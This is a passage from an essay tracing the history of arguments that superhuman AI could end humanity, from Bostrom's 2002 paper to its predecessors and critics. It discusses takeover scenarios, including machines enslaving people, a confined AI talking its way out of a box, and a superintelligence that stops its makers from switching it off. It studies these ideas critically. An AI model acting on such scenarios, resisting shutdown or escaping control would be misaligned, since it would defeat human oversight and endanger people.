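Leslie's estimate of the total risk was no more rigorous than Bostrom's 25 per cent. He first put the chance of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, then raised it to 40 per cent after considering the Doomsday Argument. In the book he put the chance of survival at perhaps as high as 70 per cent. The electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell, who reviewed the book, complained that after so much technical discussion Leslie merely said what he felt "inclined to say", when he could have combined the separate risks by ordinary actuarial methods.

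Kevin Warwick, the roboticist whose robot war scenario Bostrom dismissed in a footnote, was much surer that machines would win. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) argued that humans dominate other animals through intelligence alone, so more intelligent machines would dominate humans. He imagined rival military networks that learned to fire first. Neither side could safely switch off its own network, and people would become pawns in the machines' chess game. He expected humans to live in slavery, with "human farms and maybe even human pets".

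Bostrom's footnote does not quite fit this essay, because it describes a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability, whereas Warwick expected machines so intelligent that humans would look "woefully inadequate" beside them. The two men agreed on this difference in ability. Warwick's argument is weak in moving from intelligence to domination, because he gives the machines no reason to want human farms.

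In *How to Avoid a Robot Takeover*, a paper for a symposium on AI and ethics, the British academics Whitby and Oliver (2000) concluded that tyrannical rule by machines was possible but "neither inevitable nor probable". Warwick had cited only intelligence to explain why machines would tend to dominate, and Whitby and Oliver denied that intelligence is enough to give anyone power. Malevolent people might program a robot to want power, but Whitby and Oliver regarded this as the familiar problem of human malevolence.

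Whitby and Oliver's criticism of Warwick is sound. They considered machines that might want power and people who might make them want it. Bostrom's example of the mathematical problem contributed a case that needs neither, since the machine takes the solar system apart only to finish a calculation. The example does not answer their other point, because Bostrom still had to assume that a great intellectual advantage would give a machine the power to carry out its plan.

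Bill Joy's article in *Wired* in April 2000 was the warning that reached the most readers. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. He feared that robots would outcompete people as superior species outcompete inferior ones. *The End of the World*, a web page by a computer scientist who thinks the profession has a responsibility to know about such threats, recommends the article along with two by chemists who doubted that self-copying nanomachines would run wild. Bostrom mentions Joy only for drawing attention to some of the issues.

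Lukeprog's timeline omits the closest precedent for the idea of a badly chosen goal. In 1960, 42 years before Bostrom's paper, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* that people who cannot interfere effectively with a machine once it is running had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. One of his examples was a machine that follows its goal literally and wins a war on points at the cost of national survival.

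Bostrom was not the first academic to say that intelligent machines might exterminate people, or that their goals might be the cause. He has a stronger claim to be the first to combine a superhuman machine, a harmless-looking goal and the end of humanity's whole future in one argument, and then compare the danger with asteroids, plagues and nuclear war. None of these predecessors had done all of that. The combination was useful because it gave other people a defined risk to study. But its central example came from Yudkowsky's manuscript, so Bostrom was first only in academic print.

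Much of the surrounding argument in the two papers also had an earlier version in lukeprog's timeline.

| Idea | Earlier version | What Bostrom did differently |
|---|---|---|
| One agent may end up ruling the world | Cade, 1966: rival nations hand over their decisions to machines until one machine rules the Earth | Treated a singleton as a possible remedy as well as a danger |
| A superintelligence could help with ethics | Good, 1982: perhaps build the machine first, then ask it to solve the philosophical problems | Insisted that its makers give it good motives first |
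| People should hurry, because intelligent machines can protect against other dangers | Moravec, 1988: a growing culture can better survive viruses, asteroids and a dying sun | Made nanotechnology the main reason for haste |
| A confined machine could talk its way out | Vinge, 1993: imagine being locked up by people who think a million times more slowly than you | Cited an informal role-play as evidence |

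At Vinge's speed, the prisoner would have a year to think for every 32 seconds that passed outside.

When a reader doubted that such history was worth the effort, lukeprog replied that it could reduce hero worship and show how often people reach the same conclusion independently. Independent agreement would be some evidence for the conclusion. But Bostrom had read Moravec, Vinge and Leslie, so his agreement with them is weaker evidence than if he had reached the conclusion on his own.

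### From neglect to the best-seller list

In 2002 Bostrom was surprised by how little systematic work existed on existential risks. He suggested this was because the gravest risks came from technologies people had only begun to understand, because the subject was speculative and crossed many disciplines, and because it was depressing. Walker's experience suggests another reason, that academics stopped listening when they heard the word "transhumanism".

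Bostrom saw one advantage in the neglect. He wrote that a million dollars could make a vast difference to research on existential risks but would make almost no difference to world peace. For some years few people did this research, and he often cited himself. When Bostrom (2009) introduced existential risks in a survey of humanity's possible futures, he cited his 2002 paper.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the subject more standing in 2010 with a long article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. A summary on LessWrong, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, calls him the first to publish a major philosophy journal article on it. It adds that writers who favoured the idea would be pleased to have a peer-reviewed article by a leading philosopher of mind to cite. "Existential Risks", published eight years earlier, was also peer reviewed, but it lacked an author and a journal that other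 philosophers already respected.

Chalmers also set out Good's explosion as an argument with three premises: people will build AI of human level, this will soon lead to AI above that level, and that will soon lead to AI far above it. Each premise allows for exceptions, such as a nuclear war. He based the second on the claim that people will probably reach human level by a method they can extend, as they can extend a program but perhaps not a copy of a brain. Bostrom's essay had offered little argument here beyond the remark that the remaining step looked easier. Chalmers's claim gives a reason to expect superhuman AI, but not to expect it within days.

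By then Bostrom was also writing with Yudkowsky, his old opponent. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), a draft chapter for a Cambridge handbook, began with problems that AI might cause in the near future. It then discussed how to keep AI safe as it approached human intelligence, and whether machines could themselves have moral status. This order makes the danger from superintelligence look like an extension of ordinary engineering ethics, whereas the 2002 paper had placed it between the end of a simulated universe and a doomsday virus.

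*Superintelligence* brought the subject to the general public in 2014. Khatchadourian's *New Yorker* profile called it a "curious" book and "a dense meditation", and reported that it had become a *New York Times* best-seller. The book then replaced the papers as the usual source for some of their ideas, including differential technological development.

The 2002 definition of existential risk has lasted better. Häggström and Rhodes quoted it word for word in *Guest editorial* (2019), which introduced a special issue of the journal *Foresight*. By 2026, people well outside the circle that first published on the danger from superintelligence were discussing it. Philosophers were attacking the premises of the argument for it in academic papers, Anthropic was taking the danger into account in training Claude, and others wanted governments to ban the technology.

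### Objections to where the argument came from

The rhetorician Dale Carrico (2007), in *A Superlative Schema*, accused technological enthusiasts of repeating theology in disguise. In his account, God's traditional attribute of omniscience becomes superintelligence, omnipotence becomes greatly increased powers and very long life, and omnibenevolence becomes limitless abundance. Theologians had never managed to reconcile the three attributes, and Carrico thought the technological versions inherited that confusion along with the religious passion. He saw a fear of human limits behind that passion. He wanted democratic debate about actual science, healthcare and public investment.

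The charge of incoherence does not apply to Bostrom's definition, because a mind can greatly outperform the best humans without knowing everything. Carrico grants that no technology could be literally omniscient. A resemblance to religion does not make a claim false either. Walker noticed the same resemblance in 2001 and thought it a good reason to invite theologians.

The charge is more useful as a warning about wishful thinking. Bostrom hopes superintelligence will bring the end of disease, immensely long lives and a world of joyful games. This does look like heaven, and people who badly want something may overestimate its chances. Although the resemblance doesn't settle whether his claims are true, it gives readers a reason to check his promises with particular care, and perhaps his warnings too, since religions have also predicted the end of the world.

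An anonymous commenter objected to Carrico that sensible choices today sometimes depend on forecasts about distant technology. If a five-year-old may live for a thousand healthy years and a fifty-year-old will not, the commenter argued, that is a reason to put more effort into saving children. Carrico answered that he had nothing against foresight, but wanted forecasts to begin with present problems and reflect many people's points of view, without one group deciding on the destination in advance. This is a fair demand to make of Bostrom's essay, in which a small team chooses the top goal of a machine that will affect everybody.

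Some people who study existential risk have since criticized the field's transhumanist origins. Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three waves. The first was transhumanist. The second was linked to effective altruism and longtermism, which aim to create as much value as possible, and the third draws on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Someone in the third wave can work to prevent extinction without wanting anyone to become posthuman, so concern about extinction does not depend on transhumanism. But researchers who keep the 2002 definition still have to decide what humanity's "potential" is, because the definition includes that word.

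The origins matter most where they affected the content, as when Bostrom included "dysgenic" pressures among his crunches. This was the idea that humanity might become less intelligent if less intellectually accomplished people had more children. He played it down, noting that IQ scores had been rising and that evolution was too slow for the effect to matter before other developments overtook it. It is still an odd entry on a list of threats to the species, and it reflects a movement that valued intelligence very highly. Dropping it would not weaken the entry on superintelligence, which rests on a different argument.

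Readers can judge an argument without knowing who made it if they can follow each step, as they can with the example of the mathematical problem. When Bostrom gives a ranking or a probability as his opinion, they have to rely on his judgement, so his background and that of his referees are relevant evidence.

### Objections to the argument itself

Bostrom's subject had academic critics before he published on it. In their 1998 conference paper *Just Another Artifact*, the AI researchers Joanna Bryson and Phil Kime argued that exaggerated hopes and fears about AI distract people from its real dangers. They considered these dangers no different from those of factories, advertising, weapons or political systems, which do harm when the people in control are careless or malevolent.

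Bostrom's examples also go wrong through carelessness, so the disagreement is about control. The owner of a badly designed factory can usually close it. A superintelligence that could prevent its makers from switching it off would be unlike the other artefacts on the list. Bryson and Kime's comparison is convincing for machines that people can still stop, but they and Bostrom would have to settle whether an AI could become a machine that people can't stop. The complaint about distraction had little force in 2002, when almost nobody worked on the subject, but it has more now that governments and large companies spend time on it.

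In a 2015 essay for the IEET, the sociologist Steve Fuller criticized Bostrom's idea of existential risk from the opposite direction to Carrico, calling it "un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treated risk as a threat and never as an opportunity. He thought a disaster that killed many people was much more likely than one that killed everybody, and that the survivors could use it to make changes that would otherwise have been impossible. His model was Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist who described how society might benefit from preparing for a nuclear war. Fuller's example of such a benefit was the internet, since the US Defense Department had wanted scientists to be able to communicate after an attack.

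Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, because Fuller had in mind disasters from which people recover, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk excludes those. Fuller also wrote that the Cold War had succeeded on its own terms, because none of the worst cases happened. But nobody could have written that essay if the worst case had happened. Bostrom's paper mentions a report that President Kennedy once put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. If that estimate was roughly right, luck was much of the reason the worst cases were avoided.

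Fuller called Bostrom "precautionary", which describes the 2014 book better than the early papers. In a 2002 footnote, Bostrom wrote that strong versions of the precautionary principle easily become "unreasonably simplistic", and in both papers he wanted superintelligence to arrive early.

Fuller had a better point about Bostrom's sharp distinction between people and machines. He asked where the cyborgs were, and why a human mind should stay in a human body. He was wrong to say that Bostrom refused to consider this, since the 2002 paper discusses uploads at length. But in its passages on badly programmed superintelligence, ordinary humans face a vastly superior machine. If people improved their own minds as fast as their machines, no such gap would open. Whether they could depends on how fast the machines improve, which Hanson, Brown and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about on the Extropians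 list.

Fuller ended by discussing how people adapt to new technology. They tend to want whatever world they think is coming, because wanting it makes them feel secure, and the next generation may be glad of changes its parents dreaded. He considered this a greater danger than annihilation by machines, though he also thought that surviving such a change largely meant shifting one's values. The survivors would then approve of the change whether or not it was good, so there would be no independent way to judge it. Bostrom had the same difficulty with his false utopia. Neither man's view makes extinction less worrying, since there would be no next generation to adapt.
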